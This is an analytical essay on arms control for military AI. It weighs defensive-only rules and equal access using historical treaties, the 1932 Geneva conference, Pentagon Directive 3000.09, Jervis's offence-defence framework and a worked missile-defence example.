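# Arms control for military AI: defensive-only rules, equal access and proliferation

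## Military AI and the ways states limit weapons

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that armed forces develop or use. It includes weapons that find their own targets, software that recommends targets to an officer, programs that search satellite images, and tools for attacking or protecting computer networks. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper by a Harvard study group, estimates that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, and projects that it will reach $38.8 billion by 2028.

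Arms control is the attempt to limit weapons by agreement between states. No global agreement regulates military AI, though governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for twelve years. Two ideas for such an agreement have obvious appeal. A defensive-only rule would permit military AI for defence and forbid it for attack. Equal access would give states the same right to a capability, so that none faces a rival armed with something it cannot get. How well either could work depends on what military AI is and on how far states have managed to limit earlier weapons.

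### What armed forces do with AI

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* retells a New York Times investigation of a recent case. On 6 July 2026, Russian operators launched about six small drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front. The drones had no radio link to their operators. Software on one of them chose a target, most likely propane tanks, but the drone missed and hit an apartment building, killing three people. The Insider, reporting the same investigation, adds that the operators had sent the drones to that station and the software chose a target only in the last stretch of the flight. The evidence comes from Ukrainian commanders and specialists, who have a stake in the story, but they had the wreckage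 and could read the code on it.

Both armies more often use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, in which an operator finds and designates a target and software keeps the drone locked on it for the final seconds, after jamming has cut the radio link. Full autonomy may be spreading too. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, claims in UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* that dozens of fully autonomous drones appear near Zaporizhzhia every day, a figure that rests on his word. The military analyst Rob Lee says in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) that automatic target recognition still makes many errors.

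A decision-support system proposes targets or courses of action to a human who decides. +972 Magazine and the Guardian have reported that two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, generate and rank targets for human approval. The Israel Defense Forces reject this description. They told the Guardian that they use no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and they call Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. With any decision-support system, how much control the human has depends on the design, on how a force deploys the system, and on whether an operator can step in before the attack, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). An officer who must approve a ranked list without time to check it has little control over which targets are attacked.

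Intelligence analysis is an older use. The US Defense Department started Project Maven with Google in 2017 to recognise and classify possible targets in large amounts of surveillance data. The software company Palantir later took it over. According to the Belfer Center, the Maven Smart System is now a flagship of NATO's intelligence and surveillance work. When Ukraine retook Kherson, it used another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence. The resulting picture of Russian positions guided long-range strikes.

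In cyber operations, AI can help find weaknesses in software, either to break in through them or to repair them before an attacker can use them. The tool need not be a military product. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre gave the example in 2023 of OpenAI's GPT-4, a general-purpose commercial model that had some ability to help people launch cyber attacks, though nobody had designed it as a weapon. Developers have released much stronger models since then.

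### What a state needs to have it

The price of military AI depends heavily on what the state wants it to do. Investigators found that two of the Zaporizhzhia drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells to students and hobbyist developers and that retails from $249. A Ukrainian firm, The Fourth Law, sells a module from $150 that adds target lock to other manufacturers' drones. The firm itself claims that the module raises hit rates two to five times. Hardware like this can run a program that recognises one class of object.

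Developers train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, on thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. OpenAI's chief executive put the cost of GPT-4 at over $100 million. Lamberth and Scharre stress that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, a difference that matters for who can access these models.

A state that cannot afford to train a model can still get one. It can obtain the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and run the model itself. Developers sometimes publish weights, and people sometimes leak or steal them. A state can also pay to use a model that stays on the supplier's computers. The Belfer Center observes that Google, Meta and OpenAI dropped their earlier bans on military use, which let smaller states license models they could never build. But a supplier can switch off its service, as SpaceX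 did in February 2026 when it cut off Starlink satellite communications terminals that Russian troops were using without authorisation.

A military that has chips and model weights also needs data that match the battlefield. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The paper also warns that commanders may defer to faulty advice from a machine, so a military needs trained people who know when to distrust the system. It also needs realistic trials, such as Ukraine's tests in September 2026, in which each drone had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls.

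### The forms of arms control

States have limited weapons in several ways, and they can act at different stages, from research to use in war.

| Form | What states agree to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Give up the weapon altogether | Ban on anti-personnel land mines (1997) |
| Limit on use | Keep the weapon but renounce some uses of it | Hague rule against bombarding undefended cities (1907) |
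| Limit on numbers | Keep no more than an agreed quantity | New START, on US and Russian nuclear warheads |
| Limit on who may have it | Stop the underlying technology from spreading | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Confidence-building measure | Share information or follow common procedures, with no cap on arsenals | US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) |

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that New START expired in February 2026. They suspect it may be too early for agreed limits on AI, because governments are still working out what they want from it, and they point to confidence-building measures as the tool to use in the meantime. Lamberth and Scharre propose one such measure, an agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that would cover how uncrewed, autonomous vessels should behave near other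 ships.

States can limit weapons without a treaty. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which restricts missile exports, is not legally binding, and during the Cold War both superpowers held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement. Legal limits can also fail, as they did when armies used poison gas in the First World War.

In these terms, a defensive-only rule limits how a capability is used. Equal access concerns who may have a capability, but its aim is the opposite of the usual rule of that kind, which keeps a capability from most states.

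### Why some agreements hold and others fail

Lamberth and Scharre adapted their article from *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where they worked together. The report reviews attempts at arms control since ancient times and attributes their success or failure to desirability and feasibility.

The desirability of limiting a weapon depends on how its military value compares with its perceived horribleness. A weapon counts as horrible if it causes needless suffering, cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, or upsets the political or military order. Military value usually outweighs horribleness. Nuclear weapons are worse than chemical weapons by any measure of suffering, yet states have largely given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. States also want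 to know that the enemy will match their restraint. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which he found that violations by one side almost always brought violations by the other and concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare."

Feasibility has four parts:

- The line between allowed and forbidden has to be clear.
- States have to be able to keep to it in practice.
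- They have to be able to see whether others keep to it.
- The number of states whose consent matters should be small.

The ban on blinding lasers held. A 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons forbids lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It defines the banned weapons by their purpose instead of setting a limit on laser power, which advances in engineering would soon have made obsolete. Armies also gave up little, since they could keep lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, and this makes the ban a less encouraging precedent. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose work CNAS draws on, argued in 2015 that it was a poor model for a ban on autonomous weapons.

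The rules for submarines were clear, but they failed because a submarine could not follow them and still fight. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew aboard before sinking it. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but stopped because a surfaced submarine was an easy target even for a lightly armed merchant ship.

CNAS concludes from such cases that states have generally kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. This pattern weighs against a defensive-only rule. The Cold War missile treaties are among the exceptions. They had very complicated rules and worked for years, but they needed only two parties and governed what each side built in peacetime rather than what it did in combat.

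The account explains old cases better than it predicts new ones, because nobody can measure horribleness and states often learn a weapon's military value only by using it. Chemical weapons do have some value, as CNAS concedes, since even the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks. The reasoning can become circular if one calls them nearly useless because states gave them up, then says states gave them up because they were nearly useless. Still, the four tests of feasibility are concrete enough to apply to any proposal for military AI.

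### Why AI is harder to limit than missiles

Missiles and nuclear warheads meet those tests fairly well. They are physical objects, governments commission them, few states can make them, and they change slowly. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, follow Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison in arguing that AI differs on most of these points.

A ban on military AI would lack the clarity of a ban on gas, which every soldier understands, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Armies use the same methods to schedule repairs and to pick targets, and CNAS compares such a ban to nineteenth-century states renouncing industrialisation. An agreement would also need many parties. Using public data from 2019 to 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list examples of military AI systems from nine countries. Developers in seven of them, including Iran, Turkey and Estonia, had moved beyond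 demonstrations to deployment, and a bargain between two superpowers would leave out most of these seven.

Private companies build most AI, mostly for civilian customers. A government that signs a treaty can order its own weapons factories to stop work, but it is harder to restrict firms whose main product is not a weapon. Many governments also depend on those firms to modernise their forces.

Software is also easier to copy than a missile, since anyone with a model's weights can duplicate them at almost no cost. Meta tried to restrict access to its language model LLaMA in 2023, but the model leaked onto the internet forum 4chan. Software is also hard to identify from outside. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons to distinguish two missiles that looked identical. But a drone with last-mile autonomy and a drone that chooses its own target can share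 an airframe, camera and computer, so no external measurement will distinguish them. At Zaporizhzhia, the proof came from an unencrypted chip in the wreckage.

Military AI is also hard to limit because it can change so quickly. In 1899 states outlawed gas in projectiles, but the drafters failed to foresee one change in how gas would be used. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which the text technically allowed. Software can change a weapon much faster. A prototype American combat drone, the YFQ-44A, has already switched from one company's autonomy software to another's mid-flight, so an inspector's approval of such an aircraft could be out of date within hours.

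The contrast with nuclear weapons is only partial, however. Fujimoto and Benz describe AI as advancing in small laboratories and computing clusters, which fits drone software much better than frontier models. Training frontier models requires advanced chips that are physical, expensive and made in few places, and the United States has used export controls to keep them from China since October 2022. Lamberth and Scharre therefore regard chips as the most promising means of controlling the technology. But chip controls act on training, and they lose most of their effect once a finished model is in circulation.

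### Fear of rivals and the advantage of attack

Even a state that wants no war can have reasons to refuse limits. In a security dilemma, what one state does to protect itself makes another less safe. If a government buys drones to guard its border, its neighbour cannot be sure they will stay there and buys drones too. Both have spent money, and neither feels safer. Uncertainty about AI makes this worse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that officials who cannot tell how well the new systems work may overestimate them for fear of investing too little.

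The severity of the dilemma depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend with existing technology. When attack has the advantage, waiting is dangerous and states are tempted to strike first, but they can wait more safely when defence has it. The balance is hard to foresee. The delegates who protected "undefended" cities in 1907 did not anticipate how weak air defences would prove against bombers, and CNAS thinks the limits on bombers and submarines might have lasted longer if the balance had turned out differently.

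Military AI adds two risks of its own, and they call for different remedies. Concentration is the holding of the most capable systems, or the inputs to them, by a few states or firms. Proliferation is the spread of a military capability to states or armed groups that did not have it. With the two proposed rules, that makes four questions:

1. Would a rule that permitted military AI for defence and forbade it for attack make war less likely?
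2. Would the world be safer if every state had the same access to military AI?
3. How dangerous is it for a few states and firms to hold the strongest systems?
4. How does military AI reach states and armed groups that lack it, and does refusing them access slow the spread or speed it up?

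## What makes a military use of AI defensive

A treaty needs a firmer test than whether a weapon looks defensive, like a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, or offensive, like a bomber, because officers and inspectors will have to apply the test to machines that nobody has built yet. "Defensive" can describe how a weapon works, what it fires at, where it is placed, what triggered it or the war it is used in, and a weapon can be defensive in one of these senses and offensive in another.

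### Five ways to draw the line

Each sense gives a possible test. In the clauses below, an AI-enabled weapon is one whose software finds, chooses or follows the target. The 20 km figure is only an illustration.

| Test | How a treaty might put it |
|---|---|
| Design | No party shall build or hold an AI-enabled weapon able to hit the ground more than 20 km from its launch point. |
| Target | An AI-enabled weapon shall select no target except a munition or an uncrewed aircraft in flight. |
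| Location | A party shall use AI-enabled weapons only in its own territory, waters and airspace. |
| Trigger | An AI-enabled weapon shall fire only at something that is already attacking the people or place it protects. |
| Purpose | A party shall use AI-enabled weapons only in operations to repel an armed attack on itself or an ally. |

A test based on a weapon's design would suit inspectors best, since they could apply it in peacetime to a weapon in storage. But it has to rest on something physical, such as range, because software is too easy to change. The American arms firm Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The limit on the drone's autonomy is therefore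 partly a choice about how to use it. Range also can't be used to classify a model that finds flaws in software, where attackers and defenders want the same information.

The target test comes in stricter and looser versions. The clause in the table lets software select only munitions and drones as targets. A looser version would let it select any equipment but never people. That would permit the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar emitters. Air forces destroy radars to clear the way for bombers, so a weapon that targets only equipment can still be used to start an attack.

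A test based on location works only where states agree on the border, although it seems the easiest test to apply. Russia claims to have annexed the whole Zaporizhzhia region in 2022, including the city of Zaporizhzhia, which it has never captured. Under that claim, the drones that killed three people in the city in July 2026 were over Russian territory.

The trigger test depends on what happened just before the weapon fired. A sentry gun that shoots back at a soldier passes it but fails the target test, while a drone that brings down an unarmed surveillance drone does the reverse. A treaty could also define the trigger more broadly. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs against a state. If the invasion counts as the attack, rather than each missile, the invaded state may use every weapon it has until the war ends, which makes the trigger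 test nearly the same as the purpose test.

Judging a military use by its purpose comes closest to what most people mean by defence, but this is also the hardest test to apply, because it depends on who is in the right rather than on the machine. Russia invoked Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence, on the day it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The UN General Assembly deplored the invasion as aggression within a week, but Russia went on fighting.

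### The search for offensive weapons in 1932

Governments made a serious attempt to apply the design test at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932 with delegates from about sixty states. One of its main ideas was qualitative disarmament, in which states would abolish the weapons that most helped an attacker instead of cutting every arsenal by some percentage. This was meant to strengthen defence everywhere, so that no country would need to fear a sudden invasion.

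The American delegate Hugh Gibson proposed in April that states give up tanks, heavy mobile guns and poison gas. Later that month the conference accepted the general principle and asked expert commissions for land, sea and air to identify weapons that were specifically offensive, especially effective against national defences, or especially threatening to civilians. These properties don't always go together, since a heavy gun could break a fortress without much endangering a city, and a bomber could endanger a city without being able to break a fortress.

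Britain and the United States considered the battleship defensive and the submarine offensive. France and several smaller naval powers took the opposite view. Each side's view suited its interests, but each also had a reasonable argument. Britain depended on imported food, which submarines could cut off, and it relied on battleships to keep the sea lanes open. A country with a small navy and a long coast saw submarines as the only weapon that might keep those battleships away.

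The land experts had the same trouble with tanks. Britain was willing to call heavy tanks offensive but not the lighter ones its own army favoured. France, which owned some very heavy tanks, wanted to count only those that could overcome permanent fortifications. Germany argued that the victors of 1918 had already identified the offensive weapons when they listed the arms that the Treaty of Versailles denied to Germany, so it would have given up nothing under a ban on those arms. The air experts did little more than observe that almost any aircraft could be used in an attack.

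In June the commissions reported without a list that the main powers would accept. President Hoover then tried to end the dispute by proposing to abolish all tanks, bombers and large mobile guns, but that failed too. Germany left the conference in October 1933, after Hitler came to power, and the talks petered out in 1934.

The conference failed partly for political reasons. Germany wanted equal rights with the victors and France wanted guarantees against Germany, and a perfect list of weapons would have satisfied neither. But the experts also faced a difficulty that better faith would not have removed, because whether a weapon helps an attacker depends on geography and on the rest of the force. For example, tanks can lead an invasion or the counter-attack that drives the invader out.

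### "Offensive" in the open letter of 2015

AI researchers returned to the distinction in July 2015, when they released an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires asking for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control." They feared an arms race because they thought the weapons would need no rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them and terrorists could buy them on the black market. According to the copy published by Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for a ban, 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people signed the letter, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis.

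The letter does not define "offensive". Its one example is an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet preset criteria, which suggests that the drafters meant to classify weapons by what they target. But the word could as easily refer to a weapon's range or to the aims of the war.

Toby Walsh, one of the signatories, wrote in The Conversation on the day of the letter's release that armed forces could go on using any defensive technologies they liked. He conceded that a few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into an offensive weapon. He therefore expected a ban to stigmatise such weapons and keep them off the market, as the ban on blinding lasers had done, but not to keep the technology from existing. Relying on stigma is reasonable for a weapon that everyone can recognise, but less so here, because an army that can describe its own drones as defensive escapes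 the stigma.

The letter may have included the word "offensive" for political reasons. Welsh noted in *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* (2015) that NATO, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states had spent billions on automated defences such as Patriot and Phalanx, and would not support a ban that covered them. He was guessing at the motive, and he had declined to sign the letter, but his point about the weapons is sound, because a ban without that word could have covered machines that many governments already relied on to protect their soldiers.

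The most detailed criticism focuses on the word "autonomous" and says little about "offensive". Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of “Killer Robots”*, object that people use "autonomous" for a machine that reacts to a preset signal, for one that steers itself to a target it recognises, and for one that searches an area for something to attack. They would rather ask which functions software performs and how it shares control with a human. They also observe that the drafters took their definition from a 2012 American directive but left out the part that expressly includes weapons a human supervises and can override. The lack of a definition of "offensive" is therefore more serious, because supervised anti-missile guns count as autonomous weapons under the full definition and only the word "offensive" would exempt them.

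Two of their other objections are weaker. They doubted in 2018 that anyone could field such weapons soon, but the attack on Zaporizhzhia has made that doubt outdated. They also thought the letter was redundant because they mistakenly believed a Pentagon directive had already imposed a ten-year moratorium. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that the directive bans nothing. It requires anyone who proposes an autonomous weapon either to go through a demanding review by senior officials or to qualify for an exemption.

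### The American exemption for local defence

One of those exemptions is among the few official texts that try to say when an autonomous weapon is defensive. It stands in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023 as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before the forces field it. A weapon can skip this review if it meets all of these conditions:

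- An operator supervises it.
- It selects and engages only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people.
- It serves local defence, intercepting attacks that are urgent or that come in overwhelming numbers.
- It protects an installation with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

Of the five tests, this combines target and trigger. It has no test of location, so the weapon may protect an American base or ship anywhere. It also has no test of design, because it depends on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon. Officials must record that intention before development and again before fielding.

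The exemption lifts only the requirement for senior review. The weapon still needs realistic testing, and its operators must still follow the law of war. The exemption does not forbid offensive weapons either, but they must pass senior review. Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly confirmed that it deploys no such weapons.

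A neighbouring clause is looser because it omits the words about intercepting an attack. It exempts supervised weapons that engage equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. As written, it could cover a weapon that escorts attack drones into enemy territory and destroys any equipment that threatens them. Under a purpose test, that use would count as part of an attack.

The directive's wording may not last. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego feared that a rushed revision would weaken safeguards against hitting friendly troops and civilians. The deadline passed in early September, but it is unclear whether the revision is finished. On 16 September,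 Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the Pentagon's rule. Because a state can rewrite its own definition of local defence every year, other states have good reason not to treat that definition as a promise.

### Four weapons and five answers

The tests give conflicting results most clearly when applied to particular weapons. The first column below covers a ship's automatic gun, such as Phalanx, which fires at a missile in the last seconds before impact. The loitering munition can fly 40 km, circles over an area looking for armoured vehicles, and dives on one. The state using it is fighting off an invasion. The target-recommendation system ranks targets for an officer to approve. The interceptor drone has a range of 15 km and rams attack drones. Its owners have moved it forward to protect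 an army advancing into another country.

| Test | Ship's gun | Loitering munition | Target-recommendation system | Interceptor drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Allows | Forbids | No answer | Allows |
| Target | Allows | Forbids | Allows, if the officer really chooses | Allows |
| Location | Forbids outside home waters | Allows up to the border | No clear answer | Forbids past the border |
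| Trigger | Allows | Forbids in most attacks | No answer | Allows |
| Purpose | Depends on the ship's mission | Allows | Depends on the war | Forbids, if the army is the invader |

The ship's gun is the closest to an easy case, but the tests still give different answers. Warships spend much of their time on the high seas, where the location clause would prohibit the gun's use. An exception for international waters would solve that, but it would also cover a destroyer waiting just outside a rival's territorial sea. The purpose test would forbid the destroyer's crew from using the gun to save themselves if they were firing cruise missiles at a city in a war of aggression, and no navy would agree to that.

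Three of the clauses would sometimes stop an invaded state from defending itself with a loitering munition. Suppose an enemy tank is refuelling 30 km behind the front. The trigger clause would forbid a strike because the tank is not attacking anyone, and the target clause would forbid it because a tank is neither a munition nor a drone. Yet most people would think the invaded state entitled to destroy it. The location clause would allow that strike, but it would forbid operations like Ukraine's in June 2025, when small drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia. The purpose clause would allow that operation, since the airfields housed bombers that had been launching missiles at Ukrainian cities.

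One might try to make a loitering munition count as defensive by requiring a human to choose its target. Under American policy, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A hypothetical case in Just Security shows how this category can become hard to apply. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is doubtful that the operator selected those targets in any useful sense.

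Definitions of defensive use mostly fail to cover target-recommendation systems, because these systems fire nothing. They also have no clear location, since the computers may be in one country, the officer in a second and the target in a third. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published in War on the Rocks, says that during this year's war between the United States and Iran, the Maven Smart System, running Anthropic's model Claude, helped to generate and prioritise targets at a speed unimaginable five years earlier. The same kind of software helped Ukraine find Russian positions when it retook Kherson, and nothing in the program itself shows whether it is being used for attack or defence.

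The target clause seems to allow such a system because the officer selects the targets, but an officer with no time to check the list is mostly accepting the software's choices. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system. This would bring recommendation software under the rules, along with much of ordinary military intelligence, which a defending army needs as much as an attacking one.

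Interceptor drones should worry supporters of a defensive-only rule because an invader can use them to protect its advance. They attack only incoming machines in the air, but those machines may be the invaded state's best means of stopping the invading column. In October 1973, Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, which kept the Israeli air force from breaking up the attack. When Egyptian tanks later advanced beyond that cover, they suffered heavy losses. The missiles were defensive in every technical sense, but the offensive depended on them. Nuclear strategists similarly worry that missile defences might protect a state from retaliation after it strikes first.

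All five tests give opposite results for the victim's loitering munition and the invader's interceptor. The design, target and trigger tests forbid the loitering munition and allow the interceptor, while the location and purpose tests do the opposite. A machine or an inspector might be able to apply the first three, which depend on the weapon and what it is shooting at, but these tests can favour the aggressor. The location and purpose tests favour the victim, but they require an agreed border or an agreed account of who started the war, and states at war usually have neither.

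Combining the tests does not help much. Requiring a weapon to pass all five would allow very little besides the ship's gun in home waters on a defensive mission, while requiring it to pass any one would allow almost everything, including the invader's interceptors.

### A narrower rule

There is a good reply to all this, which is to stop trying to define defence. States could instead agree on a short list of things that a machine may attack without a human decision:

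> An AI-enabled weapon may select and engage a target without a human decision only if the target is a munition or uncrewed aircraft that is in flight and on its way to attack what the weapon protects. An operator must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it.

This rule combines the target test with the trigger test, drops the other three, and is far clearer than "defensive". Few other objects move like a missile in flight, and a human has little time to decide in the seconds available. War on the Rocks observes that automated air defences already complete engagements without human intervention, but only within a narrow envelope and parameters that a human has set in advance. The local-defence exemption shows that a large military bureaucracy can write a similar rule and work with it for years. Because so many states own such systems, a treaty that protected them would face less initial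 opposition than one that did not.

The rule is also better for the invaded state than a ban on everything that fails the target test, because the state could still lawfully use loitering munitions as long as a person chose each target. Negotiators would still argue about the scattered tanks, but the argument would be about human control, which they have some practice discussing. Disagreement over definitions has slowed the UN talks on autonomous weapons for years, and a list of permitted targets would leave negotiators less to define.

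Even a category that is clear on paper can be hard to apply, however. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Drones are harder to classify because the same small aircraft may carry a camera on one flight and a bomb on the next, and radar cannot reliably show which. A drafter could let the weapon fire only at objects on a collision course, but an army would then lose the right to shoot automatically at a drone that is finding targets for artillery.

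A more serious limitation is that this rule no longer restricts military AI to defence. It governs when a machine may act alone, regardless of whether the war is an attack. It doesn't cover target-recommendation systems or remotely piloted drones. An army could invade its neighbour, with officers approving each strike and automatic interceptors protecting its forces, without breaking the rule.

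## Whether a defensive-only rule would make war less likely

Suppose negotiators agreed on what "defensive" means and every state kept to the agreement. Supporters of the rule would still have to show that it prevents wars. President Franklin Roosevelt told the Geneva disarmament conference in 1933 that every frontier would be secure if all nations gave up the weapons that make a successful attack possible. Applied to military AI, the argument has three premises:

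1. Observers can tell defensive forces from offensive ones.
2. States can make defence prevail, so that a state with only defensive forces can stop an attack.
3. States that can stop an attack feel safe, and so have no need to arm for attack.

If all three premises held, states under a defensive-only rule would have less to fear from each other and fewer reasons to start a war. The difficulty of defining "defensive" already counts against the first premise. The less obvious problem with the other two is that a good defence can make attack more tempting between nuclear powers.

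### Jervis's four worlds

In a 1978 article about how states can escape the security dilemma, the American political scientist Robert Jervis built a table from the first two premises.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | 1. Doubly dangerous | 2. Security dilemma, but states can often all be safe enough |
| **They look different** | 3. No security dilemma, but aggression may succeed | 4. Doubly stable |

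Jervis measured the advantage in two ways. He asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, which affects how an arms race develops. He also asked whether it is better to strike first or to wait with the forces states already have, which affects how a crisis develops.

In the first world, a peaceful state has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor and may have to use them early. Europe before 1914 came close to this, at least in the minds of its leaders, who thought attack had a large advantage. Jervis thought most of history looked more like the second world, where fortifications favour the defender but the army behind them can also attack. In the third, a rival's purchases give warning of its plans, but defence may cost more than a peaceful state can afford. In the fourth, peaceful states buy defences that threaten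 nobody, and a state that buys other weapons reveals its aggressive aims.

A defensive-only rule is an attempt to reach the fourth world by agreement. Jervis thought a ban on offensive weapons was an obvious treaty to sign wherever offensive and defensive weapons really differ. But he could cite only a couple of examples, and one was a treaty in which the superpowers gave up most of their missile defences.

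### Drexler and Buterin

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI could make the fourth world possible. His *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) cites Jervis and argues that very advanced AI would supply both missing conditions. Verification systems would distinguish defensive forces from offensive ones, and AI-designed defences would protect a state without threatening others.

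Drexler's earlier essay, *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), explains how defence would win. He expects AI to speed up design and manufacturing so much that states could build far more defences than there are weapons to attack them, while inspections kept anyone from adding new offensive weapons. He does not claim that a defensive weapon beats an offensive one of equal cost.

Drexler illustrates the choice with rough payoffs. If two powers both settle for defence, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek it, each faces a gamble between 100 and −100. He thinks a race is a bad bet because victory is worth only 5 points more than peace.

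But these numbers also form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. If the rival stays defensive, seeking domination is worth 100 and staying defensive only 95. If the rival seeks domination, doing the same gives an even chance of winning, while staying defensive means certain defeat. Inspection could change this if it caught a cheat early enough to turn a sure win into a race, worth about zero on average. Any chance of detection above 5% would then make cheating worse than complying. But the victim of an undetected cheat loses everything, so a cautious government would want a much higher chance of detection before relying on its partner.

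Drexler's plan depends on an agreement that already limits attack and on inspections that work. It also assumes AI far more advanced than today's. He asks governments only to have plans ready for when the dangers of racing become obvious, not to change course now. He says that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything", but an attacker's AI might thwart the defence.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to favour defence without a treaty. His *d/acc* (2025) restates his programme of decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He argues that people should speed up protective technologies and prefer those that do not give more power to a central authority. He thinks free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy, and that when it is hard, the likely result is a period of general war followed by rule by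 the strongest.

Buterin's examples include air filters, open-source vaccines and secure software. These avoid most of the problems of defining what counts as defensive, because they are of little use in an attack. But they deal with only a small part of war, and his programme does not bind armies. He thinks militaries would be the most likely culprits in an AI catastrophe, and he expects governments to exempt their own forces from safety rules.

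A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, accuses believers in defensive acceleration of a "cult of the defensive", though it still favours careful steering towards defence. The phrase recalls the "cult of the offensive", whose belief in quick, decisive attacks helped bring about the First World War. The comparison is useful because beliefs about weapons matter as much as the weapons do. Jervis thought Europe could have been in the fourth world in the 1900s if its leaders had understood their technology. A government that trusts a defence that doesn't work could make an equally serious mistake.

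### How a shield can help the side that strikes first

Missile defence is a good test of the second and third premises because an interceptor, which destroys only things already on their way to a target, is about as defensive as a weapon can be. Nuclear powers cannot reliably protect their cities, so each depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack. As long as both sides have it, neither gains by striking first.

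In a hypothetical case, State B has 200 nuclear warheads, and State A has 100 interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of destroying the warhead it is fired at.

If B attacks first with all its warheads, A can fire at only half of them. A destroys about 80 (100 × 0.8), and about 120 arrive.

If A strikes first and destroys 90% of B's warheads on the ground, B has 20 left to retaliate with. A can now fire five interceptors at each. A warhead gets through only if all five miss, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. The expected number of warheads that get through is 20 × 0.00032, or 0.0064.

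| Who strikes first | Warheads B fires | Arriving without the shield | Arriving with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 200 | 200 | about 120 |
| A | 20 | 20 | less than 0.01 |

The shield stops 80 warheads if B attacks first and only 20 if A does. But it saves A only if A attacks first, because the 120 warheads that get through otherwise would destroy A about as thoroughly as all 200. Although A built the shield for protection, it gives A a reason to attack first. It also removes B's deterrent and gives B a strong reason to fire early in a crisis, while B still has 200 warheads.

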